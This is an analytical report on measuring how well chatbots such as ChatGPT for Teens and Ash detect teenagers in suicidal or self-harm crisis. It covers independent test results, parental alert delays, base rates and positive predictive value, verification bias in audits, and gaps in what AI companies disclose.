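"Any resource" covers the first three kinds of help listed below it but not a trusted adult, so a reply that urged a 13-year-old to tell her mother immediately but mentioned no one else counted as a miss. ChatGPT's sensitivity after launch would be 23% if only hotlines counted, and at least 94% if a trusted adult counted. As in other tests that score only replies, neither figure measures recognition alone.

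ChatGPT did better on suicide and self-harm than on the other topics combined. It named a resource in 88% of its replies to these prompts both before and after the launch, but the share that included a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. These figures are less precise than those for all 201 prompts because they cover only some of them. If 40 prompts were about suicide or self-harm, for example, the confidence interval for 88% would be about 74% to 95%.

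The share of replies that mentioned a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 44% to 0% for mood, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The fall for depression is less alarming than it looks if ChatGPT sent those teenagers to a doctor or therapist instead. The psychiatrists had judged that the prompts warranted some crisis resource, but not necessarily a hotline.

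The loss of follow-up questions may matter more for detection. Before the launch, virtually all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was safe or had physical symptoms. After the launch, only 13% of replies contained one. In one prompt, the tester wrote that a friend had said goodbye and stopped answering. A useful reply would ask where the friend was. Without such questions, a chatbot has to guess what an ambiguous message means, and a teenager who has hinted at a problem has less reason to say more.

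Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level on matched prompts. Urgent language, such as "right now", appeared in 78% of replies to the 201 prompts, down from 88%.

In the assessment, ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or help conceal it, and clinical reviewers judged much of its content sound. A chatbot can therefore avoid making a crisis worse but still fail to direct the teenager to help.

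The evidence on false alarms is thin and comes mainly from 30 ADHD prompts, 27 of which drew needless referrals. Naming a medical professional counted as offering a resource, so some of the 27 replies may have only suggested that a teenager with attention problems see a pediatrician, which would be good advice. The 30 prompts are also a small part of the 189 that warranted no crisis resource, so they provide little evidence about needless referrals on other topics.

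### The parental alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested parental alerts in two ways, one of which was a dedicated experiment. Testers created more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each one to a parent's account before starting a conversation. They played four teenagers aged 13 to 17, one suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. No parent account received an alert.

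Testers also ran the longer sets of mental health prompts over several weeks, and the accounts they used produced four alerts in total.

| | New accounts | Long test before launch | Long test after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | More than a dozen | One | One |
| Length of testing | Up to an hour each | Several weeks | Several weeks |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Explicit disclosures throughout | 541 of 990 | 251 of 450 |
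| Alerts received | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | – | Three hours and three days after the first disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Three of the alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, and one concerned disordered eating. The two alerts after the launch did not show when the conversation had taken place. ChatGPT did not repeat either alert, although testers continued with the same topics.

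The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single disclosure is. If this is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a suicide plan without triggering an alert to a parent.

OpenAI told the institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, a delay it attributed to security and scale. It later added the waiting period to a help page. A spokesperson said the tests did not "accurately reflect" how the safeguards work, because much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

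The testers checked their records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None had produced a timely alert, so they stood by their interpretation.

OpenAI's objection weakens the experiment considerably, because accounts that were not yet active cannot show which messages trigger an alert. How much it weakens the experiment depends on how many accounts were ready to send alerts. The absence of any alert would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to 26% if there were twelve such accounts, and up to 60% if there were only four.

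The delay cannot explain everything, because both accounts in the longer tests sent hundreds of prompts that warranted a crisis resource over a period of weeks, and each triggered only two alerts. Before the launch, the alerts came hours or days after the first crisis-level disclosure, while OpenAI's own target is one hour, according to the institute. In the institute's tests of mental health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes, so a faster response is possible, at least for a smaller product.

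The results don't establish that account history triggers alerts. The accounts that sent alerts differed from the new ones in how long they had been linked as well as in what testers had written, and at least some were on paid plans. In a better experiment, testers would link several accounts, wait a few days, then use some only for homework and hold crisis conversations on the others. After several weeks, they would make the same explicit disclosure on every account. If only the accounts with earlier crisis conversations sent alerts, history would be the likely reason.

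### Sources of bias in the ChatGPT test

The four areas of QUADAS-2, a checklist for bias in accuracy studies, help show the test's strengths and weaknesses.

One weakness is that the test accounts were unlike an ordinary teenager's. Few teenagers write hundreds of messages about a dozen mental health conditions within a few weeks. OpenAI reports that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. ChatGPT's memory was on during the tests, so earlier crisis prompts may have influenced later replies. The accounts used to test alerts were new and had no history at all, whereas an ordinary teenager's account would have some.

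The confidence intervals above treat the 201 prompts as independent, but many belonged to sequences on the same topic, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The prompts were also written by testers rather than randomly sampled from teenagers' messages, and the intervals don't account for the difference between the two.

Scoring the replies was fairly straightforward. Two scorers would probably agree in most cases on whether a reply names a hotline, though deciding whether it refers to a "specific" professional takes a little more judgment.

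The psychiatrists labeled the prompts before seeing any replies, which is a clear strength of the reference standard. But the institute did not calculate inter-rater agreement, and different labels could change the scores. ChatGPT offered no resource for about 52 of the 201 prompts. If another panel decided that 20 of those 52 had not warranted one, ChatGPT's score would rise from 74% to 82%. If the panel also added prompts that ChatGPT had handled badly, the score could fall.

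The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between July and late September, so it is hard to tell what caused the changes. Testers could have run the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods as a control. If mentions of hotlines had fallen only on the teenage accounts, that would have pointed to the new settings rather than a change in the model.

The results also apply only to accounts that ChatGPT treats as belonging to teenagers. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from behavior. But when testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to adults, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days, ChatGPT never moved those accounts to the teenage version.

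Makers of some of the products that the Youth AI Safety Institute evaluates help to fund it, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute says it has full editorial independence. OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

### Which conclusions hold up

ChatGPT often failed to name a resource when psychiatrists thought it should, and this finding is fairly secure. Even the top of the confidence interval, 80%, is far below the 95% the testers require. Labeling errors could account for that gap only if there were many of them and nearly all counted against ChatGPT. However, the finding concerns what the replies contained, and ChatGPT may have recognized some of the crises for which it recommended only a trusted adult.

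The evidence only partly supports the claim that the new version made crisis support worse. The share of replies with any resource fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts. If the two periods are treated as separate samples, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 5. The fall in replies with hotlines is more convincing, with an interval of about 1 to 19 points, and the disappearance of follow-up questions is far too large to be due to chance. However, the test cannot show that ChatGPT for Teens caused these two changes.

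The safest conclusion is that parents cannot count on a prompt alert, certainly not in the first hours after they link an account, as OpenAI's own explanation implies. The long tests suggest that this may also be true later, but they involved only two accounts. It is plausible that ChatGPT does not take the severity of a first disclosure into account and alerts parents only after a history builds up, but nobody has properly tested this.

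## Base rates and false alarms

Most tests with simulated teenagers consist largely or entirely of crises, but crises are rare among the teenagers who use a chatbot in a given week. A detector that looks excellent in a test can therefore raise far more false alarms than true ones once a company runs it on every account.

### Bayes' rule and a million teenage users

Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged users who are true cases, depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

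PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

The top line is the share of all users whom the detector flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share whom it flags wrongly.

Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot in one week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in crisis. (The rate is OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning or intent among users of all ages, and it may not hold for teenagers.) A detector judges each user once, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

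| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 1,425 teenagers in crisis and misses 75, but it also flags 9,985 who are not. The PPV is 1,425 / 11,410, or 12.5%, so about seven out of eight alerts would be wrong.

Even a detector that found all 1,500 crises would raise the PPV only to 13.1%, because most flags would still come from the much larger group without a crisis. To reach a PPV of 50%, the developer would have to cut false alarms to 1,425, which requires a specificity of about 99.86%.

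In a clinic where 20% of patients are cases, the same detector would have a PPV of 96%. Among 1,000 patients, it would find 190 of the 200 cases and wrongly flag 8 of the other 800. These figures assume that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same in both places, which the spectrum effect makes unlikely.

Odds make the difference easier to see. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a case by the likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 95 here. In the clinic, the odds rise from 1:4 to about 24:1. Among the million teenagers, they rise from 1:666 to only 1:7. The flag is equally strong evidence in both groups, but the odds start much lower among the teenagers.

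### When a good test is worse than none

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) addressed clinical psychologists who were using test scores to classify patients. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. A test that separates cases from non-cases well can therefore be useless when the condition is rare.

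The detector in the example fails their criterion. A rule that classifies nobody as a case would be correct for 998,500 of the million teenagers, while the detector is correct for 989,940. A detector is more accurate than that rule only if its PPV is above 50%, because its true positives, which fix the rule's errors, must outnumber its false positives, which add new ones.

The criterion counts a missed crisis and a needless flag as equally bad, which few people would accept for suicide. A rule that flags nobody is right 99.85% of the time but misses every case. A PPV of 12.5% is a good reason not to treat every flagged teenager as suicidal, but it doesn't show that the chatbot should ignore the flag.

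Meehl and Rosen also complained that published studies of psychological tests almost never reported base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they noticed that colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy. Someone who hears that a chatbot "detects 95% of crises" can easily make the same mistake and conclude that an alert is 95% likely to be real.

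Doctors make this mistake too. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and physicians at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Almost half of them said a person with a positive result had a 95% chance of having the disease. Only 11 gave the correct answer, which is about 2%.

### Yearly, weekly and per-message base rates

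The best-known figures on suicidal thoughts among American teenagers come from the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs every two years with a nationally representative sample of high school students (*Youth Health in Focus*, 2026). CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025, 14% of students had seriously considered attempting suicide, 12% had made a plan and 6% had attempted it. In 2023, the figures were 20%, 16% and 9%. More girls than boys had considered suicide in 2025 (18% against 11%).

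Verlenden, Fodeman and colleagues explain in *Mental Health and Suicide Risk Among High School Students and Protective Factors* that these questions in the 2023 survey cover the previous 12 months. A student who had suicidal thoughts for one week in January is therefore included in the figure for the whole year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 14% had suicidal thoughts in three weeks of the year on average. In a typical week, about 0.8% of students would have them. If one in ten of those students wrote to a chatbot about it that week, the base rate for the chatbot would be about 0.08%, less than a hundredth of the survey figure.

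The table shows how much the choice of base rate matters for a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The weekly and per-message rates are OpenAI's estimates for all ages.

| Question | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Has this high school student seriously considered suicide in the past year? | 14% | 94% |
| Has this user shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent this week? | 0.15% | 12.5% |
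| Does this message contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent? | 0.05% | 4.5% |

A company that put the survey figure into Bayes' rule would tell parents that 94% of its weekly alerts were correct, when the true share might be closer to one in eight.

PPV can also differ between groups of teenagers even if the detector is equally accurate for all of them. Verlenden and colleagues reported that in 2023, 41.0% of lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning students had seriously considered suicide, compared with 13.0% of heterosexual students. If weekly base rates differed by a similar ratio, at 0.45% and 0.15%, the PPV would be 30% in the first group and 12.5% in the second. A lower PPV in one group is therefore weak evidence that a detector is biased against it.

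Yu and colleagues use a rate of about 5 self-harm queries per 10,000 messages, taken from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This equals OpenAI's 0.05%, but the match may be a coincidence because the two categories are defined differently.

Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by how often such queries occur in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, failed to refuse 2.2% of the self-harm requests in one benchmark. At the rate such requests occur in WildChat, that comes to about one failure per 100,000 queries of all kinds. Testers could do the same calculation for missed crises, but most don't report enough to try it, since 166 of the 210 benchmarks in the review rely mainly or only on pass-fail proportions.

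### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Bentley and colleagues put this at roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The second definition is broader, so the two figures can't be combined to work out, for example, how many such messages each of these users wrote.

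To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote "taxonomies", detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations, and outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. It then looked for those features in real traffic. OpenAI calls the result an initial analysis and warns that the numbers may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. It gives no confidence intervals and does not report the sensitivity or specificity of the system that flagged the conversations. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the system must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

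These figures may not hold for teenagers, because they cover users of all ages and OpenAI gives no breakdown by age. The rate among teenagers could be higher, since many have suicidal thoughts and some use chatbots specifically when they are distressed. NPR reports that the way young people use chatbots is tied to their mental health, so a rate averaged over everyone may fit neither those who seek comfort nor those who only want help with homework. The rate could also be lower, because teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to OpenAI figures reported by Geo News, and so have little time to disclose anything.

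The weekly estimate also counts only explicit signs, so it would leave out a teenager who hints at being in crisis. A system that misread teenage jokes about dying would count some users who are not in crisis.

This uncertainty has a large effect on PPV. With the detector from the example, the PPV would be 4.5% if the base rate among teenagers were 0.05%, and 49% if it were 1%. Nobody outside the companies can currently say where a real product would fall, inside that range or outside it.

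### Estimating prevalence with an imperfect detector

The share of users whom a detector flags is a poor estimate of the share in crisis. In the example, the detector flags 1.141% of the million teenagers, more than seven times the true rate of 0.15%. In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem. It starts from the fact that flags come from both cases and non-cases:

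flagged share = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate).

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers from the example, this is (0.01141 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00141 / 0.94, or 0.15%, which is correct.

The correction works only if the tester knows the specificity very precisely. The next table shows what happens if the true specificity is 99.0% but the tester assumes a slightly different value.

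| Assumed specificity | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 99.1% | 0.26% |
| 99.0% | 0.15% |
| 98.9% | 0.04% |
| 98.8% | Below zero |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity can make crises look nearly twice as common as they are, or less than a third as common. A tester would need about 38,000 labeled conversations without a crisis to measure a specificity near 99% that precisely. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If the tester assumed a sensitivity of 85% instead of 95%, the estimated crisis rate would be 0.17%.

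The formula cannot correct OpenAI's 0.15%, because it requires the two accuracy figures that OpenAI left out. It is also unclear whether the 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged or an estimate already adjusted for errors. If it is the raw share, the specificity must have been at least 99.85%, because otherwise false alarms alone would have produced a higher number.

Even then, the true rate could be quite different. A system with 99.9% specificity and 80% sensitivity would flag 0.15% of users if the true rate were 0.06%. A system with 99.99% specificity and 50% sensitivity would flag the same share if the true rate were 0.28%. These accuracy figures are invented, but nothing OpenAI has published rules them out.

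### Repeated testing

In the example, the detector judged each teenager once a week. Many systems score every message, which gives them many more chances to raise a false alarm. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message flags 63% of unaffected users at least once over 1,000 messages (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A teenager who sends 20 messages a day reaches that number in 50 days. To flag only 1% of unaffected users over 1,000 messages, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 messages.

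Reporting specificity per message can therefore mislead readers about how many people a detector will flag. Suppose each of the million teenagers sends 50 messages a week and the detector has 99.9% specificity per message. About 4.9% of the teenagers who are not in crisis, or roughly 48,700 people, would get at least one false flag that week. If the detector still found 95% of those in crisis, its PPV would be 2.8%, compared with 12.5% for the detector with 99% specificity per user.

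In practice, errors are not independent. A teenager who writes horror stories or often jokes about dying may set off the detector repeatedly, while most others never do. However the errors are distributed, a rate of 0.1% per message still averages one false flag per 1,000 messages. If they all fell on 5% of users, each of those users would average 20 per 1,000 messages. Far fewer families would receive a false alert, but those that did might soon stop reading the alerts.

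Repetition also gives the detector more chances to catch a real crisis. If it catches half of crisis messages and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of five crisis messages from a teenager. A teenager who keeps using the same euphemism would probably benefit less, because a detector that misses the phrase once is likely to miss it again.

A company could reduce false alarms by acting only after two flags. If errors are independent, this would cut the share of unaffected users who trigger an action over 1,000 messages from 63% to 26%. But it would miss every teenager who discloses a crisis only once.

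Medicine more often deals with a low PPV by following a positive screen with a second, more careful test. Suppose a reviewer reads the conversations of the 11,410 flagged teenagers, confirms 90% of the true cases and clears 95% of the false alarms. That leaves about 1,282 true cases and 499 false alarms, a PPV of 72%, but raises the number of missed crises from 75 to 218. The 95% is probably optimistic, because the conversations the detector wrongly flagged are likely to be harder than average for the reviewer too.

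### How many conversations a test needs

Showing that a detector rarely raises false alarms takes many ordinary conversations. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees none can be 95% confident that the rate is below the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, that value is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

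To reach a PPV of 50% in the million-user example, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than about 0.143%. To show that a chatbot meets this limit, a tester needs about 2,100 non-crisis conversations with no false alarms (3 divided by 0.143%), or about 3,300 with one false alarm. These figures use a one-sided 95% bound. The two-sided 95% interval that many studies report would require about 2,600 conversations with no false alarms.

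Even a detector that meets the target would usually fail such a test. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have only a 12% chance of completing 2,100 conversations without a false alarm. A tester who wants a good detector to pass should therefore use many more conversations and allow some false alarms.

Published tests are far smaller than this. A standard VERA-MH run includes 20 conversations with no-risk users, and K-Bench has 40 no-risk vignettes.

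The 2,100 conversations must all be different and have the same mix of topics as ordinary use. A chatbot company has plenty of such conversations, so most of the work would be labeling them. If a clinician needs two minutes for each, labeling them all would take 70 hours. Measuring sensitivity in a random sample is much harder, because at a base rate of 0.15% a tester would have to examine about 40,000 users to find 60 in crisis.

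### Models that predict suicide

Health systems have already faced the problem of rare outcomes when trying to predict suicide from medical records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed the accuracy of such models and simulated their use in whole populations. For most models, fewer than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide, according to SMI Adviser's summary. The models were fairly good at sorting people into higher and lower risk, but SMI Adviser concludes that they are not useful on their own.

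Two other sets of results show how closely PPV follows the base rate. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* used health records and depression questionnaires to predict what would happen within 90 days of an outpatient visit. *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment* combined several sources of information about emergency department patients to predict attempts within a month. (The base rates in the table follow approximately from the published figures.)

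| Outcome predicted | Share flagged | AUC | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit | 5% | 0.86 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Suicide attempt within 90 days of a mental health visit | 5% | 0.85 | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Suicide attempt within a month of an emergency visit | 25% | 0.77 | 12% | 30.7% |

The outpatient models ranked patients about equally well for deaths and attempts, but the positive predictive value (PPV) for attempts was about 20 times as high because attempts were about 20 times as common. The emergency department model was the worst at ranking patients, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.77, yet it had by far the highest PPV.

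A chatbot's crisis flags can be correct more often than the figure of under 1% in the review by Belsher and colleagues, because that figure concerns deaths, which are much rarer than present distress. In 2021, 9 in every 100,000 Americans aged 14 to 18 died by suicide, according to Verlenden and colleagues. A model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, far better than any real model, would still have a PPV of only 0.8% when predicting those deaths a year ahead. The detector in the million-user example has the same sensitivity and specificity but a PPV of 12.5%, because the state it detects is about 17 times as common.

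Suicide attempts are more common than suicide deaths, but over a few weeks or months they are still rare outside high-risk groups. A low PPV for predicting attempts is therefore also weak evidence about detecting present distress. A detector of present distress can use the teenager's own words, while a prediction model has to infer a future act from records that may not mention suicide.

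## Measuring detection in live use

A chatbot company can use teenagers' real conversations to measure how many crises its safeguards miss, while outside testers have to invent or simulate conversations. But if the company's reviewers read only the conversations that the system flags, they won't see the crises it missed.

### Verification bias

Suppose a company runs the detector from the million-user example, and its reviewers read and correctly judge the conversations of all 11,410 flagged teenagers.

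| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | Unknown | Unknown | 988,590 |

The company now knows the detector's PPV is 12.5%, but not its sensitivity, which depends on how many crises are in the bottom row. The reviewers would see the same 11,410 teenagers whether the detector missed 75 crises (95% sensitivity), 1,425 (50%) or 5,700 (20%).

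This is verification bias, which arises when researchers check mainly the flagged cases against the reference standard. Including misses that people report makes the bias harder to notice. If ten parents complained that the system had overlooked their child, the company could calculate a sensitivity of 1,425 / 1,435, or 99%. But parents often don't know about their children's suicidal thoughts, so complaints would reveal only a few misses.

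### Sampling what the detector did not flag

In 1983 the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for verification bias. It works if reviewers also check some of the unflagged cases, and if they choose those cases without regard to who is really ill. The simplest way is to draw them at random and count each missed crisis in proportion to how many accounts it represents:

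estimated misses = crises found in the sample / share of unflagged accounts sampled.

If reviewers read 10,000 of the 988,590 unflagged accounts, they sample about 1%, so each crisis they find represents about 99 among all the unflagged accounts. If the detector missed 75 crises, for a true sensitivity of 95%, the reviewers could find the following.

| Crises found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
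|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 99 | 94% |
| 2 | 13% | 198 | 88% |
| 3 or more | 4% | 297 or more | 83% or less |

The estimate is right on average but very imprecise. Even at two minutes per account, the review would take 333 hours, and nearly half the time it would find no missed crises. By the rule of three, that result would be compatible with as many as 297 misses and a sensitivity as low as 83%. To find ten missed crises on average, the reviewers would have to read about 132,000 accounts, which would take 4,400 hours.

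Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on accounts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 75 missed crises are among 20,000 such accounts. If reviewers read 5,000 of these, they will find about 15 crises, each representing four in the full group. If they read another 5,000 from the remaining 968,590 accounts, they will probably find none, but there could still be up to about 580 more misses in that group. This approach therefore measures misses near the threshold well, but gives less assurance about crises that scored well below it, such as those described in unfamiliar slang.

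Random review also has a cost in privacy, because staff would read thousands of teenagers' conversations without any sign that something was wrong.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) searched for missed cases in real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. Ash has two safeguards. Its developers trained it to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with such resources.

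The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An LLM judge checked each one four times for suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI). When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. One positive result out of four was enough to flag a September conversation, but the researchers required three for December because the psychologists could not keep up with the false alarms.

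| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed suicidal thoughts or NSSI | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Neither safeguard gave a crisis resource | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The psychologists agreed on 97% of these conversations (a kappa of roughly 0.9). All three failures involved self-injury. In one, the user mentioned it with an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the chat. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact a person but gave no hotline. In the third, the chatbot calmed the user without offering any resources, though it had offered some a week earlier.

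Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. This understates how often Ash fails someone in crisis, because the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, Ash failed in 3.8% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 10.6%). The psychologists did not review the 456 conversations that the classifier had also flagged. If all of those were real cases, the failure rate for the two safeguards together would be 3 of 536, or 0.6%. If some were not, the rate would be higher.

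None of this would reveal a crisis that both the classifier and the judge missed, so the researchers had clinicians read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing what either system had decided. The clinicians found six cases. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five other conversations.

The researchers conclude from this, by the rule of three, that Ash fails in at most 0.50% of conversations. This bound is correct but sounds more reassuring than it should, because only 1% of the conversations contained a crisis. A chatbot that ignored every crisis would fail in only 1% of conversations. Ash missed none of the six crises, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 46% of crises.

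The random sample allows a rough estimate of the total number of cases. If 1% of all 20,000 conversations contained one, there were about 200, and the three known failures are 1.5% of them. The classifier, however, missed at least 80 of the 200, or 40%. The total could be anywhere from 74 to 433, but even at 433 the classifier missed at least 18%.

Ash did well overall mainly because the chatbot's replies made up for what the classifier missed. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources. A parental alert that depended on a similar classifier would have missed that conversation.

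The audit may also have missed milder cases. The researchers told the judge it should usually not flag someone who wished to be dead but denied any intent and was seeking help, or someone who was resisting an urge to self-harm. A clinician would probably still ask about both.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the labels. The study included only users who had agreed to share their data. The researchers left out conversations with fewer than three messages, including any in which someone disclosed a crisis, got one reply and left. They don't report users' ages, so the study doesn't show whether any minors took part or how well Ash detects their crises.

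### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI describes its safeguards for teenagers in some detail but publishes few figures on how accurate they are. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teenage version applies automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. Parents with linked accounts can get alerts in "limited high-risk situations", and OpenAI was adding alerts about eating disorders. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that both software and trained reviewers look for signs of serious self-harm before OpenAI notifies a parent.

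OpenAI also tests how its models respond to users under 18 and reports the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers six categories, including self-harm, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them. The scores measure how well replies met OpenAI's standards for teenagers on difficult examples derived from real use. They do not measure sensitivity, and OpenAI warns against using them to estimate how often failures occur in typical use.

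The same card describes a test for users in general that comes closer to measuring detection. It includes conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to recognize it from the whole exchange. OpenAI also ran this test with a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations. GPT-6 Astra improved on this test too, but the test scores the model's replies and does not cover alerts to parents.

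| Stage | What OpenAI discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | It estimates age when users don't say they are under 18 | Share of teenagers it treats as adults, and of adults it treats as teenagers |
| Reply | Scores on difficult cases | Sensitivity and specificity in ordinary teenage conversations |
| Classifier and human review | Both come before a self-harm alert | Share of crises flagged, and share of flags that reviewers wrongly dismiss |
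| Parental alert | Linked parents may get one in a serious case | Share of serious cases that lead to an alert, usual delay, and share of alerts that are unfounded |

Torney and Radesky asked for several of these figures in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* when the product launched in August 2026, along with the number of families that had linked their accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested new accounts and received no alerts. OpenAI later said that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked.

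In October, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters' coverage. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reminders work, although some of them would have stopped anyway. The press accounts include no similar figure for missed crises.

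Companies have reasons not to publish such figures. Saltz and Leibowicz note that legal sensitivity and competition limit what AI developers share about suicide prevention. A company that measured how often its chatbot missed adolescents in crisis might also have to hand the results to families who sue it.

### Age prediction as a first filter

A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult doesn't get the teenage safeguards. According to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, OpenAI doesn't verify users' ages but estimates them partly from the kinds of questions they ask, and both the parent and the teenager have to opt in to parental controls.

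Suppose 1,000 teenagers send a chatbot messages that signal a crisis in one week. The company recognizes 800 of them as teenagers, 200 of those have an account linked to a parent's, and the alert system detects 90% of the crises on linked accounts. (These numbers are invented.) The company could truthfully report a sensitivity of 90% for its alerts, but only 180 of the 1,000 families would receive an alert.

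Verification bias also affects estimates of errors in age prediction. An adult placed in the teenage version has a reason to complain and prove their age, while a teenager with an adult account usually has no reason to report it. The company therefore hears about the first error far more often than the second. To measure both, it would need a sample of users whose ages it knows from another source, including some who lied about their age when they signed up.

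Teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults are also missing from statistics on teenage accounts. If teenagers who hide their age are more often in crisis, or more careful about how they write, sensitivity among recognized teenagers will overstate sensitivity among all teenagers.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI

Other companies have announced safeguards without showing how many teenagers in crisis those safeguards miss. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. In December 2025 it described a classifier that displays a banner with crisis resources, and another that looks for users who say they are minors, so that staff can review and close their accounts. It reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in 86% of longer test conversations. These figures describe replies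 by a model Anthropic has since replaced, and they do not cover teenagers separately.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, so its protection of teenagers depends heavily on how well it estimates age. Google also said in 2025 that it would use machine learning to estimate which American account holders are under 18. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 and said in February that it was developing alerts to parents about conversations with its AI. None of these announcements included a miss rate from teenagers' own conversations.

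### School monitoring software

American schools have for years used technology similar to ChatGPT's parental alerts. Products such as Gaggle scan what students write on school accounts and alert staff to signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. In both cases, an adult may learn what a young person wrote in private.

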